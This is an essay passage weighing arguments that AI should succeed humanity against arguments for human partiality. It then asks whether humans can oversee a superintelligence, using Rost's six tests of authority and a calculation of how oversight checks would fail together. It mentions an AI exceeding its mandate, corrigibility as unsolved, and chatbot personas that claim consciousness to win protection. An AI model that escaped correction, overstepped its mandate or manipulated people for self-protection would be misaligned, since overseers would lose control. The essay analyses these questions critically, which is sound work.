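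Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets stricter conditions on what should replace us. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". A "worthy successor", as Faggella calls such an intelligence, would have to be conscious and able to carry consciousness and moral value much further than humans can. It would also keep developing new powers, which Faggella calls "potentia". Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. By this standard, replacing us with a powerful AI that felt nothing would be a disaster, because consciousness would be lost.

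### Who holds the view now

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy.

They wanted different things. Transhumanists hoped to keep some version of humanity going, with much longer lives, better brains and eventually minds uploaded to computers. Posthumanists wanted descendants who would no longer be human at all. One biologist favoured merging people with AI and then letting the AI control its own evolution, and expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from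 human writing and so the human spirit would live on in it.

Samuel considers the view highly influential. Her evidence shows that some well-placed people take it seriously, but not how many agree with it. One of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, had come to argue that AI should remain a tool. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks that few people hold the view but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence".

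Samuel also links successionism to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 to speed up AI development. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which is close to successionism. But wanting AI to develop quickly doesn't commit anyone to wanting it to replace people, and the views of some e/acc admirers are less clear. The investor Marc Andreessen has called e/acc thinkers "patron saints", but in a passage Kulveit quotes, he insists that humans will always be the masters of technology.

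### The argument for replacement

Put as plainly as possible, the successionist argument runs:

1. What makes a future good is that it contains things such as consciousness, happiness and wisdom.
2. AI could have more of these than humans.
3. If one population would have more of them than another, it should take the other's place.
4. So humanity's place should pass to AI.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, presents the most careful version of this view. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, and that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings, including ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy. Evolution shaped people to survive rather than to be happy, and their lives fall well short of what a good designer could achieve.

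Shiller then asks what we owe to people who don't exist yet. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small benefit now. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer in the ruined future would never have been born under a better policy. If ruining the climate is still wrong, our reasons for avoiding worse lives can't depend on harm to particular individuals. Shiller argues that we must have similar reasons to bring about better lives, whoever ends up living them, and that people should therefore greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice.

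Resources are limited, and a human needs a good deal of farmland. Shiller thinks that if the same land and energy could support artificial beings with much better lives, the decent thing is for our species to let itself die out and make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have artificial beings for company. Everyone would keep the right to have children, so a single community that kept having enough of them could prevent extinction.

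Some people think that human imperfections give life depth. Shiller agrees that obstacles may make lives better, but replies that designers could give artificial beings as many as were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. Others suggest improving humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects starting afresh to be easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and adds that even perfected humans would need to eat.

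### Whether there would be anyone there

Shiller sketches a reason to think that AI can be conscious, without trying to prove it. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, people could presumably build something that behaved just like a person, and it would be hard to deny that it had experiences. This reasoning applies best to an artificial copy of a brain, and much less to a system that produces similar answers by a very different process.

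In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would accept AI successors only if they met certain conditions, including being conscious. He notes that human consciousness seems closely connected with brain waves, and that existing AI has nothing like them. He would also want a society of distinct individuals, whereas the millions of instances of a model such as GPT, working together, might be more like a single mind than a nation. Finally, he would want successors to have art and curiosity, not all of which would develop on their own. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics to make them more efficiently, but it might have no use for music.

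Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind and hope humanity will one day create minds that surpass it. They oppose racing to build superintelligence partly because it might not be conscious. They argue that even a conscious superintelligence probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares imagines an AI that turns galaxies into elaborate puppet shows, all different, with nobody there to watch them.

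Doubts about whether AI systems are conscious are a good reason not to replace humans soon, but they don't address the moral claim. As Shiller points out, someone who objects to replacement only because of these doubts would have to accept it if science ever showed that AI systems had rich inner lives.

### Whether greater ability means greater worth

Faggella has described the successor as "above man as man is above rodents". This comparison can make it seem that a much cleverer being would matter more than we do, because humans are cleverer than rats and most people put humans first. But people don't rank one another by cleverness, and a Nobel laureate has no better claim to a hospital bed than a cleaner does.

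A successionist could say that ability matters indirectly. Humans can enjoy novels and friendships that rats can't, and a greater mind might enjoy things we can't imagine. This is more plausible, but it makes the argument depend on the quality of an AI's life, which ability doesn't reliably indicate. An AI could prove theorems that no human can follow and get no enjoyment from it. Other proposed measures, such as complexity, are also unreliable. Soares's puppet shows are extremely complex, and on some mathematical definitions random noise is more complex than any living thing.

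Shiller's argument avoids this mistake because it depends on how well artificial beings would live, whether or not they were cleverer than us. Page's version makes the mistake. In the *New York Times* account that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, he expected different kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and "the best" to win, but winning would show only that the winner was better at getting resources. Verdon's claim that the universe favours systems that capture more energy has the same weakness, because it could show that a future is likely without showing that it would be good.

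### Whether better lives justify replacing ours

Killing people to make room for happier beings would be wrong, however happy the new beings were. Otherwise it would be permissible to kill an unhappy tenant and give the flat to a happier couple. This is a sufficient objection to the view that it wouldn't matter if AI killed everyone. It doesn't apply to Shiller's proposal, because Shiller wants to reduce human births rather than kill anyone.

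Shiller still has to show that dying out would do little harm to the living. Many people care about their projects partly because others will carry them on, and many want grandchildren. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher gives Shiller some support by arguing that our lives gain meaning from the prospect that human-like lives will continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide this. But people could create artificial offspring for this reason and still have children.

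Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They would consider an AI successor only if something like an incurable virus threatened to wipe humanity out, so that the AI could preserve and pass on that value. An AI that was sentient, conscious and rational would presumably have such value too. They can still oppose replacement, because someone who values a thing absolutely won't exchange it for something with more of the same kind of value, just as parents wouldn't swap their child for a happier one. It is less clear that this argument protects people who haven't been born.

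Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues against comparing populations from no particular standpoint. In his example, simply adding up happiness can favour a hundred trillion AI systems whose lives are barely worth living over a billion joyful humans. He proposes that a community instead multiply each being's well-being, *w*, by its connectedness to the community, *c*, and add up the results. A being's connectedness is the share of the community's "pattern" that it carries, including its history, relationships and projects. Beings that carry the same piece of the pattern split the credit for it, so making a trillion identical AI systems only divides the same credit among more of them.

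If the pieces are independent, the total is the sum of each piece's size multiplied by the average well-being of everyone who carries it. The total therefore depends on average well-being, not population size. Suppose humans carry the whole pattern and have a well-being of 5, for a total of 5. If AI systems with a well-being of 10 replace them, having picked up 60% of the pattern from human writing, the total becomes 0.6 × 10, or 6. So under Hendrycks's formula, replacing humans with the barely contented AI systems in his example would be worse, but replacing them with Shiller's much happier ones could be better if those systems inherited enough of human culture. Keeping the humans as well would be better still. If a far larger AI population shared 60% of the pattern with them, and humans alone carried the rest, the total would be about 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8.

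Defenders of successionism can use results like this against their critics. They argue that anyone who rejects replacement must say what makes a future valuable. If the answer is happiness, love or curiosity, some other being might have more of it. If the critic refuses to answer and says that people may pursue what they want, then AI developers and their AI may do the same.

The second half of this dilemma is weak, because a person can look after their own family without thinking that everyone else may do as they please. The first half is largely right, because a theory that gives no special weight to humans or to existing beings will probably favour replacement in some imaginable case. But that doesn't mean it would favour replacement in any case we are likely to face. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend only the claim that some form of succession might one day be good, and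 then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default would be good.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment, suggests that successionism appeals to people because it relieves several discomforts at once. Many AI researchers continue their work despite knowing the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, and almost nobody wants to be the villain. It is also sad to think that machines may make one's talents obsolete, and frightening to think about extinction. Successionism lets researchers see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, and see the future as good even if there are no humans in it.

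According to Kulveit, this view draws on material that was already available, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaigns against racism and speciesism, and the belief that progress is unstoppable. AI systems may now spread the idea too, because a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can lead people to protect it.

Kulveit explains the appeal of successionism while setting aside whether it is true, though he believes it is false and dangerous. His explanation can't settle that question, because people can have a strong motive to believe something that is also true. A reader of the essay objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Shiller gives a similar explanation for the opposing view, attributing people's reluctance to accept replacement to the bias of creatures attached to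 their own existence.

The explanation can weaken an argument from authority. If AI researchers would be drawn to successionism whether or not it was true, then the belief of some eminent ones is poor evidence for it. The same applies to the much larger number of people who find it repugnant. Kulveit's direct objections, which he puts in an appendix, make a stronger case against successionism. Humans don't yet understand consciousness or value, so replacing humanity might permanently destroy something whose importance nobody had recognised. And since most people want their children to inherit the future, the main ways of bringing succession about are force and trickery.

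### If humans lived on without leading

Even if the argument for replacement is sound, it gives little reason to end humanity. Suppose artificial beings get ten times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. If they had all the resources, total well-being would be 1,000 units, and if humans kept 1%, it would be 991. Human extinction would add less than 1%, and keeping some humans would insure against the possibility that the artificial beings felt nothing. Shiller allows that "a token number of human beings" might live on in small communities for the sake of diversity.

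So the argument is mainly about who should get most of the resources. It doesn't establish who should govern, because a being with a wonderful life may be a poor ruler. Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't make someone the boss applies equally to having the best life. An artificial population might even flourish under laws that humans made.

A sound argument for this view would show that a future in which humans live on but no longer lead could be much better overall than one in which they stay in charge. Humans could still be worse off in that future, because overall value can rise while some individuals do worse. Some people would also still not want it. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans, but opposes succession anyway because its author prefers their own kind. Shiller would call that preference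 a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex.

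## The view that humans may side with their own kind

When Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human," according to a news report that *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes. Most people would probably give the same answer, but they might struggle to explain why preferring their own species is any better than preferring their own race.

In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from late in his life, the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that people may give special weight to humans simply because they are human, and that they can defend this without claiming that humans are superior to anything. He was mainly arguing against philosophers who write about animals, but his argument also applies to AI because it doesn't depend on humans being the most intelligent beings.

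### Mattering to the universe and mattering to people

For centuries most Europeans believed that humans had a special place in the universe, either as the finest part of creation or as sinners whose fate deeply concerned God. Later writers such as Bertrand Russell dwelt on how small and short-lived humans are. Williams thinks both groups wrongly assumed a cosmic scale on which humans rank high or low. If no such scale exists, humans can't have fallen short on it.

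Humans matter more to other humans than other animals do, which Williams finds unsurprising. A firefighter can therefore risk death for a trapped human, but not for a trapped hamster, without believing that humans matter more to the universe.

This argument is a good reply to Page's talk of "cosmic evolution" and to anyone else who thinks the universe wants AI to succeed us. It applies equally to people who defend human primacy by calling humans the universe's greatest achievement. It is weaker against Shiller's case for artificial replacement, which depends on how good lives are for the beings who live them.

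Williams suspects that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, still rely on something like the cosmic scale. Many of them imagine an ideal observer who knows of all suffering and cares about all of it equally. Williams thinks that taking in every creature's pain at once would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone who let that awareness guide their actions would destroy the planet.

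Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, two of Williams's main critics, reply that the observer would also take in happiness and so would have good reason to spare the planet. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams by recalling that Ivan Karamazov, in Dostoevsky's novel, asks whether you would create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. Grau suspects that no sane and decent person could take in the world's pain and find much consolation in its pleasures.

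That may be true, but people can judge impartially without feeling what everyone affected feels. A health official can divide a budget fairly between two towns without sharing each patient's pain. Singer uses "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for this human capacity for equal concern, according to an essay on his work in The New York Review of Books. Williams gives a reason why people needn't feel obliged to take up that standpoint all the time, but he doesn't show that they can't take it up.

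### Why a list of abilities won't do

*Science and Speciesism* credits Singer with popularising the word "speciesism". He thinks killing a typical human is more serious than killing a typical animal, but only because humans tend to have traits such as self-awareness, rationality and a moral sense. He calls a being with these traits a "person", whatever its species, and would assess each individual separately for them.

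Williams asks why these properties should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, since we also value that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again assumes a cosmic scale of value. Williams adds that if any product of evolution is spectacular, it is the variety of insects, yet that doesn't stop people from using insecticide.

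Savulescu answers that we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whether or not we disapprove of it. Grau replies that if some reasons don't depend on our attitudes, a reason to care about humans could be one of them. This is possible, but the case for it is weaker, because almost anyone in severe pain can tell you that it is bad, and nothing comparable supports the importance of species.

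AI makes it riskier to base humans' moral status on a list of abilities, because an AI might surpass people in them. One reply is that everyone above some threshold of understanding counts equally. Savulescu prefers to treat moral status as a matter of degree, and accepts that on his view smarter people have more of a right to live. But if people matter because they are human, they don't matter less when an AI has greater abilities.

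Kieran Setiya reaches a similar position by thinking about disability. In *Humanism* (2019), he argues that humans have rights against us that other animals lack, and that people born with severe cognitive disabilities have the same worth as everyone else. Theories that base moral standing on abilities have always had trouble explaining this equal worth. If these people's standing doesn't depend on what they can do, other people's presumably doesn't either. But Setiya compares humans with other animals, so his conclusion leaves open whether humans would also take priority over an AI system with a mind as rich as ours.

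### Williams's visitors

At the end of the lecture, Williams imagines intelligent aliens arriving on Earth. If they want to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and that we should defend ourselves as we would against a tiger. In a harder case, the aliens are kind and reasonable, and they run peaceful societies much more successfully than we do. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs.

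Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters' slogan might be "Stand up for human beings", which Williams regards as a moral appeal, much like a Basque separatist's call for loyalty to the Basques. He thinks people already act on loyalty to their species whenever they help someone just because that person is human. They seldom need to mention this loyalty, because no other creature on Earth can call for loyalty to a different species.

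The collaborators want to follow only principles that any rational being could accept, including the aliens. Williams argues that this could take them further than they expect:

1. The shared principles may not justify our prejudices, or even our being allowed to keep them.
2. If the aliens can see that these prejudices lead to injustice, the collaborators should agree to give them up.
3. The aliens, who know our history well, may conclude that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us.
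4. The collaborators might agree. If they hesitated, they could not be sure that their hesitation wasn't one more self-serving prejudice.

At that point, Williams says, only one question seems to remain: "Which side are you on?"

Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. But if removal really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome our "tribal" instincts and accept it. Savulescu says that people might still be rationally justified in resisting out of self-interest. Grau points out that this avoids the question of whether someone with purely universal principles could resist on moral grounds.

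Many people who want morality to be impartial could condemn the removal without any special loyalty to humans. They could believe, for example, that every person, human or alien, has a right not to be killed for the greater good. Williams's case is a serious problem for those who only add up consequences, as Singer does, but much less of a problem for the rest.

### If the visitors only wanted to govern

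AI might take control without removing anyone. To see what loyalty to humanity would require in that case, suppose the aliens take over every government and run it better than we did. They leave everyone alive, cure most diseases, and don't interfere with anyone's language, religion or family.

Someone loyal to humans could welcome these aliens. Parents who love a sick child take the child to the best hospital they can find, even if all the doctors are foreign. If loyalty to humans means wanting them to do well, the aliens are giving loyal humans what they want.

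People who are loyal to a group often want it to run its own affairs. A Basque separatist would not be persuaded by hearing that Madrid would mend the roads faster. Williams writes of people thinking about how "this human estate or settlement should be run", and under the aliens such thinking would have no effect. A loyal human could object that the aliens were making our history for us, even if they were making it well, and guaranteed health and comfort would not answer this objection.

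This view, however, depends on valuing self-government as well as humans. In 2014 most Scottish voters chose to stay in the United Kingdom, and many of them were surely as attached to Scotland as the people who voted to leave. Similarly, someone who votes for the aliens could be as attached to humanity as someone who votes against them.

People who side with humans as humans have even less reason to mind that the aliens are more able. Football supporters don't usually change clubs when another team goes top of the league. For people loyal to humans in this way, losing first place in ability is worrying only if they lose something else as a result, such as self-government.

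### The comparison with racism

Critics say that "because she's human" is no better a reason than "because he's white". Williams replies that racists have rarely relied on race alone. When challenged, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they mistreated. People who favour humans seldom make such claims to defend their preference, and Williams thinks this is because the preference is more basic than any reason they could give for it. He admits that it could still be a prejudice.

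Savulescu objects that racists could drop the false claims and simply prefer their own race. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but someone who simply preferred their own race would still be racist. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, describes Buck, a white man who favors white people because he disrespects Black people. Buck has never given much thought to anyone's moral status, so the problem with his racism isn't a bad argument.

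Williams has a better argument, based on who can ask for a justification. A white man who thinks the only question about Black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because Black people can speak for themselves and demand reasons. Williams says that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, since they can neither ask for a justification nor understand one.

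This difference makes a preference for humans over cows much easier to defend than one for humans over AI. AI systems can already ask for reasons and dispute them, although it is uncertain whether any of them has interests at stake. Williams says that anyone who met his aliens and wondered only how we should treat them would seriously underestimate the problem, both ethically and probably prudentially. Refusing to listen to an AI system comes closer to what is wrong with racism the more the system resembles those aliens.

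Williams also notices that many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He doesn't explain why, but part of the reason is presumably that a powerful group's loyalty harms outsiders more. If so, "humans first" is a more troubling slogan today, when developers can delete AI systems at will, than it would be under AI rule.

### Whether species membership is arbitrary

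Savulescu also complains that being human amounts to having certain chromosomes or being able to breed with other humans, and that neither matters morally. Barnett similarly charges that it is arbitrary to privilege human values over AI values. Savulescu asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care much, so he concludes that species membership doesn't really matter to us.

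Grau concludes instead that the example shows only that we don't care about the biologist's definition of a human, since we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human. The idea of a human that matters to us is the everyday one, which is much older than genetics and already has moral content. Here Grau follows Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita. Diamond observed in 1978 that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think or feel, so we can't be respecting it for its abilities. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who would judge individuals by their own characteristics, admits that his view makes this custom hard to justify. He asks whether this should make us doubt his view or the custom.

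Jaquet does not defend speciesism but expects most people to agree with Grau about what "human" means. Jaquet discusses two characters that Travis Timmerman invented. Anomaly is born to human parents, but a mutation has altered her DNA so much that geneticists would put her in another species. Irene has human DNA, but a scientist's drugs have made her look exactly like a dog. A definition based on genes leaves out Anomaly, and one based on visible traits leaves out Irene. Jaquet thinks most people would insist that both are human and that the definitions are wrong.

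The everyday idea of a human is less arbitrary than a chromosome count, but vaguer. If a silicon neighbour is one of us, perhaps a computer simulation of someone's dead grandmother is too, or a robot that grew up in a family. Moravec and Sutton speak of AI as our offspring. Someone who agreed with them could feel loyal to AI for much the same reasons Williams felt loyal to humans, and his argument gives us no clear way to show that this person has drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

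### How much a shared species can justify

McMahan wrote his doctoral thesis under Williams and admired him greatly, but found the lecture "a profound disappointment". He accepts that our relationships can give us stronger reasons to help some people than others, but argues in his memoir *Bernard Williams* that they do not give us weaker reasons to avoid harming everyone else. You should save your own child before a stranger, but killing a stranger is hardly less wrong than killing your child. Similarly, people might be right to help a human before an animal with a similar mind, but this wouldn't make it acceptable to torment the animal.

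McMahan adds that some relationships justify much more favouritism than others. Being someone's parent justifies a lot, but being their fellow citizen justifies little, since you have hardly more reason to rescue a stranger from your own country than one from abroad. McMahan counts belonging to the same species among the relationships that justify little, along with belonging to the same race.

Suppose some AI systems have interests like ours, and a city has too little electricity for both its hospital and the computers those systems run on. McMahan's argument might allow the city to supply the hospital first, but it would not allow the city to torment the AI systems for fun or make them suffer to save its residents a little money.

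The argument about weak ties is less persuasive when the issue is control. You may have little more reason to rescue a compatriot than a foreigner, but you can still object strongly if a foreign power annexes your country. A group's claim to govern itself doesn't seem to depend on how much its members owe one another. Humans could therefore owe one another quite little as individuals and still have a strong claim, as a group, not to be governed by others.

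Grau's defence of Williams is modest. He holds that being human can count morally, but that deciding when and how much it counts is a separate and difficult task. He also allows that an animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's, so his view doesn't rule out the same for AI systems.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. A village might keep its medieval bridge, for example, even though engineers could build a more beautiful one in its place. We can value the bridge as the particular bridge it is, and not just for its beauty. The villagers may also value it because of their own connection with it. Cohen more briefly considers the idea that we should accept some things as given instead of trying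 to improve everything.

Cohen admits that conservatism of this kind is "an expensive taste", because it means giving up some value to keep things that have value. *Question of Conservatism* (2008) quotes this remark and objects that Cohen has turned a bias into a principle. None of us would swap the people we love for strangers we would get on with even better, but perhaps this shows only that love distorts our preferences in a fortunate way.

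Other philosophers agree with Cohen about many examples but explain them differently. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants to maximise value can count a thing's history as part of its value, so the old bridge might be worth more than the new one. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers an "object-affecting" account, which focuses on what destruction does to the thing itself, to explanations based on the mere fact that the thing exists or on our attitude towards it.

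Shiller's plan for a peaceful human extinction involves killing no one, so it is hard to say which individual it would wrong. Cohen's idea offers an objection that doesn't depend on finding one. A conservative in Cohen's sense can say that humanity is valuable and already exists, and that we should not let it go merely because something better could replace it. But Cohen says this bias toward existing things has limits. A person who would keep an old bridge unless a new one was twice as good might have to accept replacing humanity with artificial beings whose lives were ten times as good as ours.

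Cohen's argument is harder to use as a defence of human rule. He wants to preserve existing things that are valuable, so defenders of human rule must first show that it is valuable in itself. Absolute monarchy lasted for centuries, and few people think we should have kept it. If Christiano is right that democracy has value of its own, Cohen's argument gives us a reason to keep existing democracies, but not human dictatorships, even if AI would govern somewhat better.

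Wanting to conserve humanity's first place in ability is even odder, because humans can lose that place without changing at all, when something else improves. We could keep it only by holding everything else back, or by improving ourselves fast enough to keep up, which a conservative might not want either.

### Preferring one's own family

Nina Panickssery's 2025 essay *Why I am not a successionist* argues for partiality without relying on a theory of value. Panickssery prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and would not kill or sterilise them to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She favours humans over AI in the same way. She expects strangers to agree that everyone may prefer their own family and that most people want their descendants to exist, though she doesn't think strangers ought to prefer her family to their own.

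Panickssery would accept humans changing a great deal, provided that each generation came from the last and endorsed the change. To illustrate what she objects to, she imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas gradually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Our own evolution from apes was different, because no one replaced anyone at any particular moment. She might even accept a faster version of this process inside a computer, if every generation really lived.

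Williams is loyal to human beings as a species, whereas Panickssery would accept descendants who were no longer human. Because her standard is descent, she would not accept an AI that people built from scratch, even if it resembled us more closely than our distant descendants will.

One reader objected that she appeals to a preference "hardwired" by biology, although people also have a hardwired urge to hurt those who oppose them, which they try hard to suppress. Another replied that this urge gets in the way of our other goals, while a preference for our own kind need not. The first reader wasn't convinced, because they also wanted there to be happy AI systems, and a world full of humans might leave no room for them. So even if a preference is natural, people still have to consider what acting on it would do to others, as parents do when they refuse to harm a stranger to get a kidney for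 their child.

Panickssery concedes that if human extinction were almost inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a good successor, but she objects to choosing extinction when people have an alternative. Her argument barely applies to AI that governs humans but lets them have children. If the llamas had taken over the government but left the chimpanzees free to breed, a chimpanzee who cared only about its descendants would have had much less reason to object.

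### From partiality to a right to rule

People don't need to appeal to partiality to justify defending themselves against an AI that tries to kill them, since an impartial bystander could approve and even help. Partiality matters in stranger cases, such as when removing humanity would be best overall or when, as in Shiller's plan, humanity would die out without violence. Williams, Cohen and Panickssery all give people some reason to keep humanity going in such cases, though Singer would reject that reason if the stakes were high enough.

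They also give people some reason to put human interests first, for example by spending income from AI on pensions before projects that only AI systems care about. If the AI systems have moral standing, McMahan's limit still applies, so people may help humans first but may not do whatever they like to the systems. If the systems have no interests of their own, nobody needs a theory of partiality to justify putting humans first.

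Even if humans may side with their own kind, this doesn't entitle them to rule over other beings with moral standing. "I'm human" is no better an answer to Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", than "I know best". Parents may favour their daughter when they choose whom to help with the rent, but this doesn't make her the rightful mayor. If she did become mayor, people would expect her to stop favouring her relatives. Similarly, people who openly put humans first are, if anything, poorly qualified to govern AI systems with interests of their own.

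Partiality, together with the value of self-government, can at most support the claim that humans should run human affairs. That would be enough to object to the well-meaning aliens, but it wouldn't give humans authority over distant galaxies or over how AI systems live among themselves. The claim is also fair to both sides, since AI systems that cared about their own kind could make the same claim about AI affairs.

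Williams thought that humans and aliens might be too different to live together, and that the best they could then do would be to agree not to attack each other and keep their distance. Humans and AI would find it hard to keep their distance, because AI systems run on people's computers and do work that people rely on. The two would have to agree on who makes decisions about power stations, land and the law, and humans could insist on fair terms only if they were still able to refuse unfair ones.

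## Whether the less capable can keep control of the more capable

People can refuse unfair terms from someone who knows far more than they do. Few members of a parliament could run a central bank, but parliaments still give central banks their instructions. Patients likewise decide whether to have an appendix removed, though few could perform the operation. If people could manage AI in the same way, they could still decide what happens when they are no longer the most capable.

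### How people control experts

Politicians are often tempted to boost the economy before an election and leave the next government to deal with the inflation. Many countries therefore let an independent central bank set interest rates. Its economists know much more about money than the politicians who oversee them, and voters can't remove them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) describes how these economists still have to answer for what they do. The bank publishes minutes of its meetings, its leaders explain their decisions to the legislature, and politicians choose their successors.

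A legislature's finance committee can oversee a central bank without knowing how to forecast inflation. If the target was 2% and prices rose by 9%, its members can see that something went wrong, and their staff economists can tell them whether the governor's excuses make sense. Legislators can also change the bank's mandate.

Patients can't judge how well a surgeon stitches an artery, but they can ask how the surgeon's previous patients fared, get a second opinion or refuse the operation. A client decides whether to settle a case or fight it and can dismiss a lawyer who won't listen. The opposing lawyer has an incentive to point out mistakes the client would not have noticed.

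People control experts by monitoring them, checking their records, consulting their rivals and dismissing those who perform badly. These methods make up for one another's weaknesses. A surgeon trying a new operation has no record of performing it, but another surgeon can say whether the plan is sound. Doctors sometimes protect a bad colleague, but patients can still go elsewhere. A patient under anaesthetic can't dismiss the surgeon, so hospitals have good reason to check surgeons' records beforehand.

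Social pressure helps too. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the arrangement's success partly to the community around the dictator, which expected him to give up power and could punish him if he didn't. Julius Caesar became dictator for life four centuries later. He escaped these limits because he commanded an army, and he didn't need to be cleverer than the senators to do so.

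Oversight can fail even when the overseers are much more capable than what they oversee. Wisconsin courts used COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, but its developer kept its workings secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court, which could not compel the developer to disclose them, let judges consult the program when sentencing as long as it came with warnings and did not determine the sentence. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no more accurately than untrained volunteers with very little information.

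### Six tests of authority

Rost asks whether such arrangements would still work if the expert were a superintelligence. Rost considers a system with one limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People can suspend or dissolve the system, and they must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that it is aligned at least enough to try to do its job.

Rost applies six tests, drawn mostly from political theory. Failing any one of them is enough to make the arrangement inadequate.

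| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions, and does it have a right to make them? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Does it disclose what it does, answer for it and face penalties? | Falls short, but technical progress may help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
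| Non-domination | Can the people under its power effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't handle? | Fails, but better institutions may help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions may help |

The gap in ability causes the four outright failures, however engineers build the system. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Nobody had a reason to state this assumption while every government consisted of humans. For John Rawls, political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for using it. A judge's 200-page opinion can meet this standard, because a diligent reader can follow it. Republican theorists want people to be able to contest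 power, which requires them to recognise when someone abuses it. Even Raz, who thought an authority could be legitimate if people did better by following it, assumed that they could tell whether they were doing better.

People might fail to understand an AI's decision because they can't see how the AI reached it. Better research tools could solve this problem, and for COMPAS a law against secrecy would have been enough. But people might also see every step and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Rost expects this of a superintelligence, because an AI that used only reasoning that humans could follow would lose the advantage that made it worth consulting.

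Institutions might do more to protect subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle a decision should make it. A superintelligence would do almost everything better than a town council, so there would always be a case for giving it more to do. Legislatures might hand over one task after another, each by a proper vote. In a pandemic, the superintelligence might exceed its mandate with such good results that legislators approved afterwards. It could also argue, often correctly, that its own task depended on decisions in a related field.

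Rost proposes writing firm limits into law and having an independent body enforce them. The European Union's experience suggests that weaker limits don't achieve much. In 2012 twelve national parliaments formally objected to a proposed EU regulation on the right to collective action, which includes strikes. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among member governments. Under the rules, the Commission could have gone ahead despite the objections.

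Resilience is a problem because if a single system failed, everything it ran could fail too. Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another, but sees no such remedy for legitimacy and non-domination. Nobody has yet worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of a system far more capable than anyone who might contest them.

### Why the checks would fail together

A central bank that is weak on one check can still be strong on another. Its minutes may be vague, for example, but its governor still has to face a committee that knows what to ask. Rost argues that the checks on a superintelligence would weaken at the same time, because citizens assessing its reasons, committees questioning it and opponents looking for abuses all need the ability to judge its work independently, and they would all lose it.

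Suppose a legislature, a court and the press each notice four in five of a government's bad decisions, and their failures are unrelated. One bad decision in 125 gets past all three. Now suppose that AI makes the decisions, and that three in ten of the bad ones are too complicated for any human to assess. All three checks miss these, so even if they work as well as before on the rest, about 31% of bad decisions get through. Adding a fourth, equally good human check would lower this figure by less than half a percentage point.

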